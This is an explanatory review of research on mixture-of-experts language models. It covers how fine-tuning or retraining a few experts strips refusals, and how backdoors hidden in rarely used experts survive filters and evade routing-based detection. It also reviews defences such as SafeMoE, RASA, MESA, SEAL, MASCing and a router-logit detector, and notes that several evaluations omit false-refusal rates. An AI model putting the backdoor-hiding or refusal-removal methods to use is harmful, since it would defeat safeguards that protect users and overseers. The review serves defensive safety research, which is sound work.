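Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. A small number of harmful examples can weaken the model's refusals, and even harmless data can weaken them somewhat. In *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) asked whether this happens because fine-tuning sends harmful requests to different experts, a change they call safety routing drift. They presented a defence against it, SafeMoE, at ICLR in 2026.

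To measure drift, they run a harmful instruction through the original model and the fine-tuned one and compare the router's probabilities at the instruction's last token. If pᵢ is the original probability for expert i and qᵢ is the new one, the drift in a layer is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the router originally gives three experts probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the drift is 0.09. If it swaps the first and third probabilities, giving 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the drift is 1.17. The measure is 0 when nothing changes and has no upper limit. It grows fastest when an expert the original model relied on loses most of its probability.

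The researchers fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on two separate datasets. The harmless set had 5,500 general instructions, and the harmful set had 5,000 dialogues to summarise and 500 harmful examples. Drift and the share of unsafe answers increased during training on both sets, but more with the harmful one. In OLMoE, the drift was largest in the upper layers.

Earlier work found that further training barely changes how much OLMoE uses each expert overall. Both findings can be true, because routing can shift for harmful requests without much effect on expert use across all text.

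Kim and colleagues report a strong correlation between drift and unsafe answers, but they calculated it over successive points in training, when both were rising. Almost anything that grows during fine-tuning would show the same correlation. A better test of whether drift causes unsafe answers is to prevent the drift and see whether the model stays safe.

### The SafeMoE penalty

SafeMoE adds a penalty for drift to ordinary fine-tuning. The full objective is

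L = L_task + average of KL(softmax(z⁰/τ) ‖ softmax(z/τ))

L_task is the usual training loss on the customer's data. The vectors z⁰ and z are the router logits of the original model and of the model being trained, and the average covers all layers and a set of 100 harmful instructions.

When the temperature τ is low, the penalty mostly serves to keep the experts that the original model ranked highest. For example, with two experts whose logits are 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 when τ = 1, but 0.88 and 0.12 when τ = 0.5.

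Calculating both terms at every step would be slow, so the method alternates between them:

1. Before training, record the original model's router logits at the last token of each harmful instruction.
2. Fine-tune on the customer's data for one pass through it.
3. Run the harmful instructions through the current model and adjust its weights to reduce the KL penalty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.

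The penalty needs only the instructions, without sample answers or refusals. For OLMoE, it added 17 seconds to a training run of 809 seconds, or about 2%.

### What SafeMoE achieved

The next table shows the percentage of harmful instructions that got an unsafe answer, as judged by Llama Guard 4. The first three models were fine-tuned on the mixed set of summaries and harmful examples. The other five had a harsher test and were fine-tuned on 500 harmful examples only. "Best rival" is the most effective of four defences designed for dense models.

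| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Best rival | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0 | 62 | 13 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | – | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | – | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | – | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | – | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 78 | – | 8 |

SafeMoE worked in every model. Its weakest result was with OLMoE when the task was writing database queries. The model still gave unsafe answers to 17% of instructions, compared with 64% without the defence.

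SafeMoE lowered scores on the customer's task by about a point at most, partly because Kim and colleagues chose τ to keep the drop within 1%. On a set of exam questions, Mixtral 8x22B scored 78.4% with SafeMoE and 66.5% after unprotected fine-tuning, so the penalty also prevented some damage from the harmful examples.

The evaluation of SafeMoE leaves out false refusals. This matters because SafeMoE raised the routing probabilities of the top experts for harmful instructions above their original levels, and Qwen1.5-MoE became slightly safer than the original model. Tests of summarising and exam questions would not show whether the models had also begun to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

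The success of SafeMoE also does not prove that routing by itself keeps a model safe. In the main tests, fine-tuning changed only small components added to the attention layers, not the routers or experts. Harmful requests could therefore reach different experts only because the hidden states entering the routers had changed. The penalty could restore the routing only by moving those hidden states back towards their original values, at least in the directions that affect routing. The experts may also need information in the same hidden states to refuse a request, so restoring them could improve safety apart from any effect on routing. A penalty on the hidden states that ignored routing would be a useful comparison, but the paper does not include one.

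They ran one test in which training could change the whole model. OLMoE's unsafe answers fell from 58% to 2%, so the method can also work when the experts are trainable. But ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to preserve the routing, and an attacker with the weights can train the model specifically to keep the routing unchanged.

### Retraining the experts on the usual route

Zhang and colleagues designed RASET for an attacker with full control of the weights. They fine-tuned five to eight experts in each of five models and froze everything else, including the routers. This changed 0.12% to 0.95% of each model's parameters.

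Under a strict three-stage test, the attack succeeded in 50.5% of cases on average, ranging from 29.5% in Phi-3.5-MoE to 71.5% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A classifier labelled only 3.1% of the models' answers harmful when there was no intervention. The average MMLU score fell by 7.5 points, so the models were noticeably worse but still usable.

As their main control, Zhang and colleagues tuned the same number of randomly chosen experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and got a strict success rate of 8.2%, compared with 61.5% for the selected experts. The choice of experts therefore matters a great deal. However, tuning the experts with the most routing weight on harmful prompts gave 58.5%, so it may be enough to retrain any experts that handle a large share of harmful requests, whether or not they have a special role in safety.

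The researchers then repeated the attack with SafeMoE's penalty in place. The table shows strict success rates.

| Model | Without SafeMoE | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 61.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 71.5% | 53.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 50.5% | 40.5% |
| Average | 61.2% | 46.2% |

SafeMoE stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Zhang and colleagues attribute that reduction to the penalty limiting how far the experts could change.

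Preserving the routes does not protect the experts they lead to. If an attacker retrains an expert to comply, a defence that keeps sending harmful requests to that expert helps the attacker. A more complete defence would also have to limit changes in the experts' outputs on harmful inputs. The extra safety training in the Misrouter study did this, and it reduced attacks even though the routing still shifted.

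SafeMoE can still be useful for its intended purpose despite this result. Anyone with a copy of the weights can leave out the penalty, or any other defence applied during fine-tuning. But a fine-tuning service controls the training, and its customers normally can't choose which experts to change. Whether a customer could achieve the same effect through the choice of training data alone is an open question.

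### Hidden triggers in a published model

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the input. An attacker could add one to an open-weight model and publish the result as an improved version.

In *BADMOE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether rarely used experts are a good place to hide a backdoor. In Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE-16B, they altered the attention layers and two experts that each model seldom used for a given task, and left the router unchanged. The backdoors made the models give a chosen label to a text, insult the user or refuse a harmless request. None made a model comply with harmful requests, so the results concern the general risk from tampered models more than the loss of refusal.

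The models produced the insult on 98% to 100% of inputs with the trigger, and the refusal on more than 99%. On ordinary inputs, they performed about as well as a model fine-tuned on clean data. Across 2,464 varied texts without the trigger, the backdoor fired once in DeepSeek and never in the other two models.

Conventional backdoors that ignore routing often did almost as well, and on the insult task in Mixtral the best of them did slightly better, with a success rate of 98.7% compared with 97.8% for BadMoE. The larger difference was in how well the backdoors withstood defences. A filter that deletes unusual words reduced one conventional backdoor's success rate in Mixtral from 97.5% to 36.5%, but BadMoE's only from 100% to 96%. After fine-tuning on 4,000 clean examples, the compromised Mixtral still had a success rate of 92.5%.

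Rarely used experts are convenient for the attack but not essential. On the insult task in Mixtral, the success rate was 97.8% with rarely used experts, 96.2% with moderately used ones and 80.8% with random ones. In OLMoE, random experts reached 95.3%, and on a news-classification task every choice of experts exceeded 90%. In another test, the two altered experts were rarely used on the attacked task but were the most used in their layer on an unrelated one. The backdoor still worked, and performance on the unrelated task did not suffer. Checking or deleting only a model's idle experts would therefore not guarantee safety. Wang and colleagues found that removing the experts rarely used on the attacked task disabled the backdoor but substantially damaged other abilities.

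Their causal test is cleaner than most of those for refusal. Restoring the two experts' original weights, or setting their outputs to zero, reduced the backdoor's success from at least 98% to 0 of 200 inputs in all three models. The same changes to two other experts had almost no effect. Forcing ordinary inputs through the altered experts never produced the hidden behaviour, so the backdoor needed both those experts and the hidden state that the trigger creates. A behaviour can therefore depend on two experts when someone has deliberately put it there, but this is little evidence about whether ordinary safety training concentrates refusal in the same way.

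Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, assumed an attacker who controls the training data and the fine-tuning. Using their method, BadSwitch, they trained Switch Transformer, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE-16B on data in which half the examples contained a trigger, and restricted triggered inputs to a selected group of experts in each layer. The backdoor worked on 90% to 100% of triggered inputs in classification tasks and 53% to 100% in writing tasks. On one task with Switch Transformer, it worked on 90% of triggered inputs with the selected experts, compared with 53% and 42% with two randomly chosen groups.

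BadSwitch may not be a realistic threat to people who download a model, because the restriction on routing has to be in force when the model runs. When Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version without the restriction, its average success rate was at most 15.7% on any task. On the sentiment test with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, where Zhao and colleagues had reported 100%, it was 9.3%. The lower figures come from a rival team's adaptation, but a normal copy of the model would not apply the restriction.

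### Whether routing records reveal a trigger

Zhao and colleagues argue that these backdoors are hard to trace because routing is complex and changes with each input, but they did not test a detector on routing records. Their method should leave a clear sign in those records, because every token of a triggered input in Qwen1.5-MoE could use only 12 of the 60 routed experts in each layer, and ordinary text would be unlikely to stay within the same 12.

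Wang and colleagues tested a simple check on BadMoE, in which a user would count how often each expert is active and look for unusually high counts. Even when all 800 test inputs contained the trigger, the altered experts were less active than the median expert.

This happens because the trigger is only two tokens long, so it has little effect on the total. In OLMoE, one altered expert processed 1.9% of tokens without the trigger and 7.8% with it. Even after this fourfold increase, the expert doesn't look unusually active, because an average OLMoE expert processes 12.5% of tokens. Comparing each expert with its own normal rate would be more sensitive, at least in OLMoE. In Mixtral, one of the two altered experts rose only from 19.6% to 22.8%, and the other became slightly less active.

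Routing records for individual tokens contain a much stronger signal. In all 2,400 triggered inputs checked after training, at least one token of the trigger reached at least one altered expert. A defender would not know in advance which tokens or experts to examine, and ordinary rare words may also activate unusual experts. Neither team tested whether a detector could distinguish triggers from such words.

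## Training methods meant to make safety less fragile

If refusal can fail when an attacker silences, avoids or retrains a few experts, developers might use training to make it harder to disable. Researchers proposed three methods for this in 2026. RASA retrains the experts that jailbreaks use unusually often. MESA trains refusal into a larger set of experts, chosen to limit damage to other abilities. SEAL trains it into the shared experts, which process every token. All three are meant to improve a model's safety, whereas SafeMoE only preserves the existing routing while a customer fine-tunes the model. MASCing adjusts a finished model's router scores without retraining.

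### The routing shortcut

When a developer fine-tunes a whole MoE model to refuse jailbreaks, the training loss falls whenever refusals become more likely, whatever the cause. The experts that used to answer jailbreaks might learn to refuse, or the router might learn to send jailbreaks to experts that already refuse. If training mostly changes the router, the unsafe experts stay as they were, and an attacker who finds another way to reach them gets the old behaviour back.

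*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, from Stony Brook University, calls this an alignment shortcut. To test for it, the researchers recorded which experts the original OLMoE used while reading jailbreak prompts. They then forced the fine-tuned model to use those experts while reading the prompts, but let it route normally while replying. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4o-mini judged harmless under three published kinds of jailbreak.

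| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepInception | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Restoring the old routing removed between half and three quarters of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. The rest remained, so some experts must have changed too. Mixtral showed a similar drop. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* adds some support for the general idea, since training only OLMoE's routers was enough to produce a chosen behaviour on inputs with a trigger.

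The comparison with RASA is less fair than it looks. RASA hardly changes the routing, so forcing the old routing on a RASA-trained model disturbs it little. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the routing five to nine times as much, and the experts had learned to work with the new routes, so any unfamiliar routing might have disrupted them. The fine-tuned model also used the supposedly unsafe experts only 15–18% less than before, a modest change for a model that is said to bypass them.

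Ordinary fine-tuning was also a weak baseline here. It left OLMoE refusing 72% to 100% of the harmless requests in XSTest, depending on the jailbreak it was trained against, and reduced its score on school mathematics problems from 62% to between 1% and 37%. Developers normally mix ordinary tasks into the training to prevent this, and a model trained that way might rely on the shortcut either less or more.

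### Repairing experts before the router

RASA tries to block the shortcut by training the experts and the routers at different times:

1. Collect pairs of prompts, each consisting of a plain harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers.
2. For each expert, subtract its activation rate on the plain requests from its rate on the jailbreaks. Select the experts with the largest differences, about 10–15% of each layer.
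3. Freeze the routers and all other experts, and train the selected experts to respond to the jailbreaks with varied refusals.
4. Freeze the experts and train the routers to send jailbreaks along the same routes as plain requests. The loss is KL(p_plain ‖ p_jailbreak), averaged over the layers, where each p is the average routing distribution for one group of prompts.
5. Discard the pairs that no longer meet the conditions in step 1, and repeat for three rounds in total.

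RASA uses "safety-critical" in an unusual sense. It selects experts that the model uses more on jailbreaks, to find those that help produce harmful answers. *SAFEX* instead looked for control experts among those that a model uses on plain requests but not on jailbreaks.

After training on all three jailbreaks, OLMoE gave harmless replies to 98–100% of new requests, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate rose from 4–9% to 100%. Scores on general tests stayed about the same or rose, but false refusals on XSTest increased from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3. For Qwen3, finding the experts took about an hour and a half on one H100 graphics processor, and each round of training took nine minutes on four H100s.

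These scores are for the kinds of jailbreak used in training. After training against persuasive rewriting alone, Qwen3 gave harmless replies to 6% of the DeepInception prompts and none of the FlipAttack prompts. Training against all three kinds also worked on requests from a different benchmark, but that test used the same three jailbreaks.

Most of the benefit comes from retraining experts. Without the router step, OLMoE gave harmless replies to 88–100% of the jailbreaks it was trained against. With only the router step, it gave harmless replies to 18% of FlipAttack prompts and 8% of DeepInception prompts, lower rates than the original model's. Routing a jailbreak like a refused request is therefore not enough to make OLMoE refuse it. This fits the earlier evidence that refusal depends on what the experts receive and do, as well as on which experts the router selects.

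The evidence that RASA picks the right experts is mixed. Restoring the selected experts' original weights reduced the share of harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while restoring an equal number of random experts reduced it only to 92%. But RASA changes a minority of experts, so most of the random ones probably had nothing to restore. A better test is to copy the repaired experts into the original model, which raised the share of harmless replies from 10% to 74%.

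Another control trained random experts instead. In OLMoE, this stopped the targeted jailbreak just as well and often protected better against the others. After training against FlipAttack alone, 96% of replies to DeepInception were harmless with random experts, compared with 18% with RASA. However, false refusals were 22 to 72 percentage points higher across both models. The team takes this as further evidence of the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that many experts can learn to refuse, and careful selection mainly limits how often they refuse harmless requests.

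### Spreading refusal across more experts

*MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the concern that safety depends on too few experts. The researchers compared routing on 500 examples from a safety dataset with routing on 500 general instructions. Routing favoured some experts heavily in both cases, but it was concentrated on a narrower set for the safety examples. The general instructions probably covered more subjects and formats, which would also spread their routing, so the difference may have nothing to do with refusal.

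Their method first decides which experts to train. It ranks experts by how often the model uses them on the two datasets combined, from f = 0 for the most used to f = 100 for the least used, and gives each a cost:

C(f) = 1 / [(f + a)(100 − f)²]

The constant a is 20 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The cost is lowest at f = (100 − 2a)/3, about a fifth to a quarter of the way down the ranking. With a = 20, the cost is 1.3 times the minimum for the most-used expert and 23 times the minimum for an expert at f = 90.

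The reasoning is that the experts used most on safety data have little left to learn about refusing, while rarely used experts are fragile. A proof supports the fragility claim, but it assumes that an expert's sensitivity to changes rises steeply as its use falls. The BadMoE backdoor altered two rarely used experts with almost no loss of performance, so such experts are not always fragile, at least when only a few change.

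MESA combines the costs with the experts' existing rates of use, so that it avoids large changes to the routing, and selects the top 15% of experts in DeepSeek and 10% in Qwen3. It then trains those experts on safe answers and trains the router towards a target. If the original model gives expert i the probability pᵢ, the target for a safety prompt is proportional to

pᵢ × exp(−Cᵢ/ε)

where ε controls how strongly cost matters. Suppose three experts have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values of C/ε are 1, 0 and 2. The products are 0.221, 0.300 and 0.014, and dividing by their sum gives targets of 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03. The cheap second expert overtakes the first, but the third does not suddenly become important. For ordinary prompts the cost is zero, so the target is simply the original routing.

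The table compares MESA with other training methods. "Safe" is the percentage of safe responses on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, and "maths" is the score on school mathematics problems. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and STAIR trains a model to reason about risks before it answers.

| Method | DeepSeek, safe | DeepSeek, maths | Qwen3, safe | Qwen3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
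| Original model | 43.4 | 56.0 | 75.3 | 96.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.7 | 16.2 | 95.0 | 65.6 |
| GRPO | 44.1 | 59.1 | 94.4 | 96.4 |
| STAIR with preference tuning | 83.6 | 15.5 | 98.6 | 93.4 |
| *SAFEX* tuning | 64.0 | 63.5 | 96.4 | 96.1 |
| MESA | 90.9 | 66.1 | 97.7 | 96.4 |

MESA clearly did best in DeepSeek. In Qwen3, GRPO and *SAFEX* tuning came close to MESA on both measures. MESA also lowered Qwen3's score on programming problems from 75.6% to 69.4% and on difficult science questions from 54.0% to 49.5%. GRPO reduced the science score by less and did not reduce the programming score.

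The selection of experts also explains less of the result than the name "decentralised" suggests. When Sun and colleagues trained the selected experts and the router in Qwen3 without the routing target, the model's mathematics score fell to 49.2%. Adding the target brought the score back to 96.4% and raised safety slightly. In this model, keeping ordinary prompts on their usual routes seems to have prevented most of the damage.

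The researchers then tried to break the trained models by silencing experts that are active on safety data. In most settings, models trained with MESA withstood this better than the original model and models tuned with *SAFEX*. The researchers did not test the heavier silencing from *Large Language Lobotomy*, which adapts to each prompt.

Sun and colleagues also used a published attack that forces changes in routing token by token. Their conference slides list success rates on DeepSeek of 0% for MESA, 15.4% for *SAFEX* tuning and 22.7% for GRPO. The paper adds that supervised fine-tuning and STAIR also reached 0%, so results from this attack cannot show that spreading refusal out is better than ordinary safety training. The 0% for supervised fine-tuning is also hard to reconcile with the routing shortcut, which should make ordinary fine-tuning vulnerable to forced routing, although the two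 teams used different models, data and attacks.

MESA's evaluation has no test of false refusals, so some of the gain may come from refusing more often.

### Training the experts that process every token

Using a shared expert is a simpler way to keep refusal training always in use. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) found that both shared and routed experts contain neurons that respond more strongly to harmful prompts. These neurons were 63–89% as dense in the shared experts as in the routed ones, depending on the model.

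SEAL leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to the shared experts, equal to between 0.06% and 0.25% of the model's parameters. It uses about 41,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers and a standard method called direct preference optimisation. For each pair, the loss is

L = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(safe)/π₀(safe)) − ln(π(unsafe)/π₀(unsafe))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability for the original model, β is 0.1 and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the safe answer by 2 and lowers that of the unsafe one by 3, the loss falls to −ln σ(0.5), or 0.47. A variant called SEAL++ also penalises changes that affect the neurons already linked to harmful prompts.

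The next table shows attack success rates in percent, before and after SEAL. A second language model judged the replies and counted only those that complied with the request as successes. The fine-tuning attack trained each model on 300 harmful examples. In the last two columns, the attacker, knowing that the defence protects shared experts, disables safety-related neurons only in the routed experts.

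| Model | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Malicious fine-tuning | Harmful requests, routed experts pruned | Jailbreaks, routed experts pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 27.5 → 15.6 | 66.4 → 57.5 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 39.4 → 14.8 | 67.1 → 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3 → 8.5 | 70.1 → 46.8 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 74.2 → 13.8 | 88.1 → 54.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 53.6 → 33.8 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 48.0 → 25.5 | 58.2 → 62.1 |
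| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 31.9 → 24.0 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 5.9 → 13.2 | 38.2 → 49.1 |

SEAL worked well against plain harmful requests but much less well against jailbreaks, which still succeeded 40% of the time on average, and malicious fine-tuning, which succeeded 64% of the time. In the first two models, the trained shared experts compensated for much of what the attacker pruned. But pruning attacks on Qwen3.5 worked better against the defended model than against the original, and the same happened in GLM when the attacker added jailbreaks.

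Meng and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5's shared experts are too small to make up for the lost neurons, and that training them may also have disturbed the routed experts that supported refusal. The sizes fit this explanation, since the defence backfired only in the two models with the fewest shared neurons per layer, GLM (1,536) and Qwen3.5 (512), and not in DeepSeek (2,816) or Qwen1.5-MoE (5,632). Four models are too few to confirm this, but Qwen3.5 is the most recent of them, so the method may work poorly on some newer designs.

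An experiment on Qwen1.5-MoE compared training the shared experts with training three routed experts per layer, which changes about as many parameters. Harmful requests succeeded 13.1% of the time after training the shared experts with SEAL++, and 22.2% after training the routed ones. Training both reduced the rate to 8.2%, and to 4.8% when an attacker pruned neurons in both kinds of expert. The paper's abstract attributes the 4.8% to combining SEAL with router-level defences, but the results table lists it under training both kinds of expert. Jailbreaks without pruning succeeded slightly more often after training both (61.8%) than after training only the shared experts (56.5%).

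The average score on five general benchmarks fell by 1.4 points at most. As with MESA, the main results include no false-refusal rate.

### Changing the router scores without retraining

An operator who cannot retrain a model could use MASCing, by te Lintelo and colleagues. It trains a small separate network to predict, from the router logits across a whole conversation, whether the model will respond safely. It then searches for a fixed set of adjustments to the logits that would make this network predict a safe response, with a penalty that keeps most adjustments close to zero. When the model runs, each expert's logit z becomes

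z′ = z + ασs

where s is the adjustment for that expert, σ is the usual spread of logits in its layer and α sets the overall strength. The adjustments apply only during prefill, while the model reads the prompt. Training the small network takes about five minutes on one H100.

Across seven models, MASCing raised the share of multi-turn jailbreak conversations that produced no harmful or incoherent reply from 52.5% to 83.9%. SteerMoE, which forces safety-linked experts on, reached 58.4% in the same test. The choice of experts matters. Moving MASCing's adjustments to random experts within each layer left the two models tested slightly less safe than with no adjustment.

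The defence lowered scores on three tests of general ability by an average of 3.8 points, a larger drop than with SEAL. It also increased refusals of harmless reasoning questions by 3.3 points, but few of those questions would sound dangerous, so XSTest would have been a harder check. The defence's strength, α, needs careful tuning. Phi-3.5-MoE withstood 80.8% of the conversations at its chosen setting but only about 20% when α was too high. The method can also be used to loosen refusals, so whoever controls the adjustments can change what a model will write. A different set of adjustments made four models write adult content more often.

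### Protection at each level of access

| Method | Prompt-only attacker | Attacker who controls the running model | Attacker who controls the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASA | Strong against the kinds of jailbreak used in training | Survived a return to the old routing | Not tested |
| MESA | Strong in both models | Withstood some silencing and one routing attack | Not tested |
| SEAL | Strong against plain requests, moderate against jailbreaks | Helped in two models, backfired in some tests of the other two | Weak against 300 harmful examples |
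| MASCing | Strong against multi-turn jailbreaks | None, because the attacker can remove the adjustments | None |

The last column matters most for open-weight models, which these methods can protect only if developers apply them before release. Even then, an attacker might retrain a few experts, as in RASET. Neither the RASA paper nor the MESA paper tests this.

All three training methods also leave the attention layers unchanged. Steering results from Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention matters for refusal, as *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) also notes. A model with well-defended experts could therefore still be vulnerable to fine-tuning through the attention layers, as in the SafeMoE experiments.

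The hardest test of a defence is an attacker who knows how it works, and the four teams tested this to different extents. The RASA team built an attack that uses the model's internals to prepare text meant to route a request around the repaired experts. It succeeded on 85% of requests to the original OLMoE, 60% after ordinary fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. This result is encouraging but covers only one attack on one model. The RASA-trained model did much worse against a team of AI agents that adapted their approach over several turns, replying harmlessly in only 20% of cases. A version trained on conversations reached 45–55%.

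Te Lintelo and colleagues tested MASCing by telling an attacking model that fixed routing adjustments were in place, without revealing them, and giving it five attempts at each of 100 harmful goals. On average across three models, the attacks failed for 74.3% of the goals with the defence and 30.7% without it. SEAL's attacker knew which kind of expert to avoid but did not otherwise adapt to the defence. Sun and colleagues did not design an attack against MESA, although an obvious one would be to find and silence the newly trained experts.

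### Redundancy and specialisation

Training many specialised experts to refuse might weaken their specialised abilities. In MESA's tests, training all of Qwen3's experts on safe answers reduced its mathematics score from 96.7% to 31.2%.

However, GRPO also updated the whole model and kept the score at 96.4%, with nearly the same safety as MESA. The damage therefore depends on the training method and isn't an inevitable result of involving many experts. One reason may be that an expert can hold more than one skill, as the studies of individual neurons found. After MESA's training, the experts used most on programming tasks overlapped more with those used most on jailbreaks disguised as programming, and the overlap reached 23% in DeepSeek. Sun and colleagues interpret this as programming experts learning to refuse while keeping their original skill, and DeepSeek's score on one programming test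 was unchanged.

SEAL avoids much of the conflict by leaving the routed experts unchanged, but it needs shared experts large enough to do the extra work. Making them larger would add computation for every token or take capacity from the routed experts, which slightly lowered performance in the OLMoE tests.

General benchmarks may also miss the skills most at risk. An expert that mainly helps with a rare language or an obscure file format could lose that ability without affecting the model's mathematics score. A more direct test would measure the model's performance before and after training on the texts where each retrained expert is most active.

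Training more experts to refuse may also increase false refusals, because a harmless request is then more likely to reach an expert that reacts to an alarming word. RASA's control with random experts fits this pattern, since it protected against more kinds of jailbreak but refused far more harmless requests. Measuring false refusals matters most for MESA and SEAL, because they involve many experts or every token.

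## Reading router outputs to detect harmful requests

The defences in the previous section change how a model behaves. An operator could instead leave the model unchanged, use its router scores to detect harmful requests, and block them before the model answers. This only requires the scores to differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests, so the operator does not need to find experts that produce refusals.

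In *Reading, Not Manipulating*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses router outputs to identify harmful requests. They built it for two vision-language models with MoE layers, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Kimi-VL-A3B, which take images as well as text.

### Five combinations of image and text

An image and a text can each be harmless alone but harmful together. The HoliSafe benchmark therefore labels the image, the text and the combination separately, which gives five categories.

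| Category | Image | Text | Together | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | safe | safe | safe | A photo of a house, with a question about its type |
| Unsafe combination | safe | safe | unsafe | A photo of a disabled parking space, with a request for a funny caption |
| Unsafe text | safe | unsafe | unsafe | A question about how to cause disruption at a train station |
| Unsafe image | unsafe | safe | unsafe | A picture of a street fight, with a question about what is happening |
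| Both unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | A question about making a colleague uncomfortable, with an image labelled unsafe |

These labels are so broad that if a model only describes the street fight, that counts as a successful attack. Yang and colleagues also identified refusals mainly by looking for stock phrases, so almost any reply without one counted as a success. Their attack success rates therefore measure how often a model answers requests that HoliSafe labels unsafe, and many of those answers would not help a wrongdoer.

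### From router logits to a refusal

The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the image and text through the model as usual, and record the router logits at the last token of the prompt in every MoE layer. Qwen3-VL has 48 such layers with 128 experts each, so this gives 6,144 numbers.
2. Standardise each number by subtracting its average over the training examples and dividing by its standard deviation.
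3. Calculate P(unsafe) = σ(w · x + b), where x is the list of standardised logits, w holds one learned weight for each, b is a learned offset and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).
4. If the probability is at least 0.4, begin the reply with a fixed refusal. Otherwise, let the model answer normally.

The last token is a sensible choice because attention lets it draw on the whole image and question. The model already computes the router logits, so the detector adds only a weighted sum. It has 6,145 parameters for Qwen3-VL (6,144 weights and the offset) and 1,729 for Kimi-VL.

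Yang and colleagues trained their detector by logistic regression on 1,000 requests from each HoliSafe category and 200 harmless questions about images from another dataset. The Qwen3-VL detector has more weights than training examples, so many sets of weights could fit those examples perfectly. A penalty on large weights makes the detector less likely to rely on accidental patterns, but only testing it on new requests can show whether it works.

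### Results on HoliSafe

The first row shows the percentage of safe requests that each model refused. The next four show attack success rates, also in percent.

| Requests | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-VL with detector | Kimi-VL | Kimi-VL with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (false refusals) | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Unsafe combination | 50.5 | 2.0 | 97.0 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe text | 15.0 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 0.5 |
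| Unsafe image | 84.5 | 14.5 | 93.0 | 13.5 |
| Both unsafe | 15.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| Overall error | 33.6 | 4.4 | 67.8 | 5.4 |

The detector greatly reduced attack success in every unsafe category. It was least effective on unsafe images, where roughly one request in seven still got an answer. False refusals increased slightly for Qwen3-VL, but Kimi-VL refused four times as many safe requests as before.

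The overall error is the average of the five rows above it, so the unsafe categories make up four fifths of it. A system that refused every request would have an overall error of 20%, lower than any of the alternatives that Yang and colleagues tested, which were safety instructions in the prompt, fine-tuning and expert steering. The best of these had an overall error of 23.1% for Qwen3-VL and 25.0% for Kimi-VL. The separate rows are therefore more informative, and the detector still does well on them.

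The alternatives failed in different ways. Telling Qwen3-VL to judge the safety of the image made it refuse 56.5% of safe requests. The best fine-tuned version of Kimi-VL refused 28.5% of safe requests and still answered 45.5% of requests with unsafe images. Steering lowered Qwen3-VL's overall error by only 1.5 points and Kimi-VL's by less than one. But the fine-tuning was light, so heavier training might have achieved more.

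The exact rates are uncertain because the test sets may have been smaller than described. The paper describes 1,000 requests per category, but nearly all the rates in its main results are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200 requests per category. If there were 200, Qwen3-VL refused 11 safe requests, and its true false-refusal rate could plausibly be from 3% to 10%.

### Tests on other datasets

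Yang and colleagues also applied the detector, without retraining, to two other safety benchmarks, MISHard and MM-SafetyBench. For Qwen3-VL, attack success fell from 57% to 0% on MISHard and from 23% to 0% on MM-SafetyBench. For Kimi-VL, it fell from 97% and 82%, respectively, to 0%.

These samples contained only unsafe requests, so refusing everything would also have given 0%. The results show that the detector can recognise unsafe requests from other sources, but they don't measure how often it would flag safe requests from those sources.

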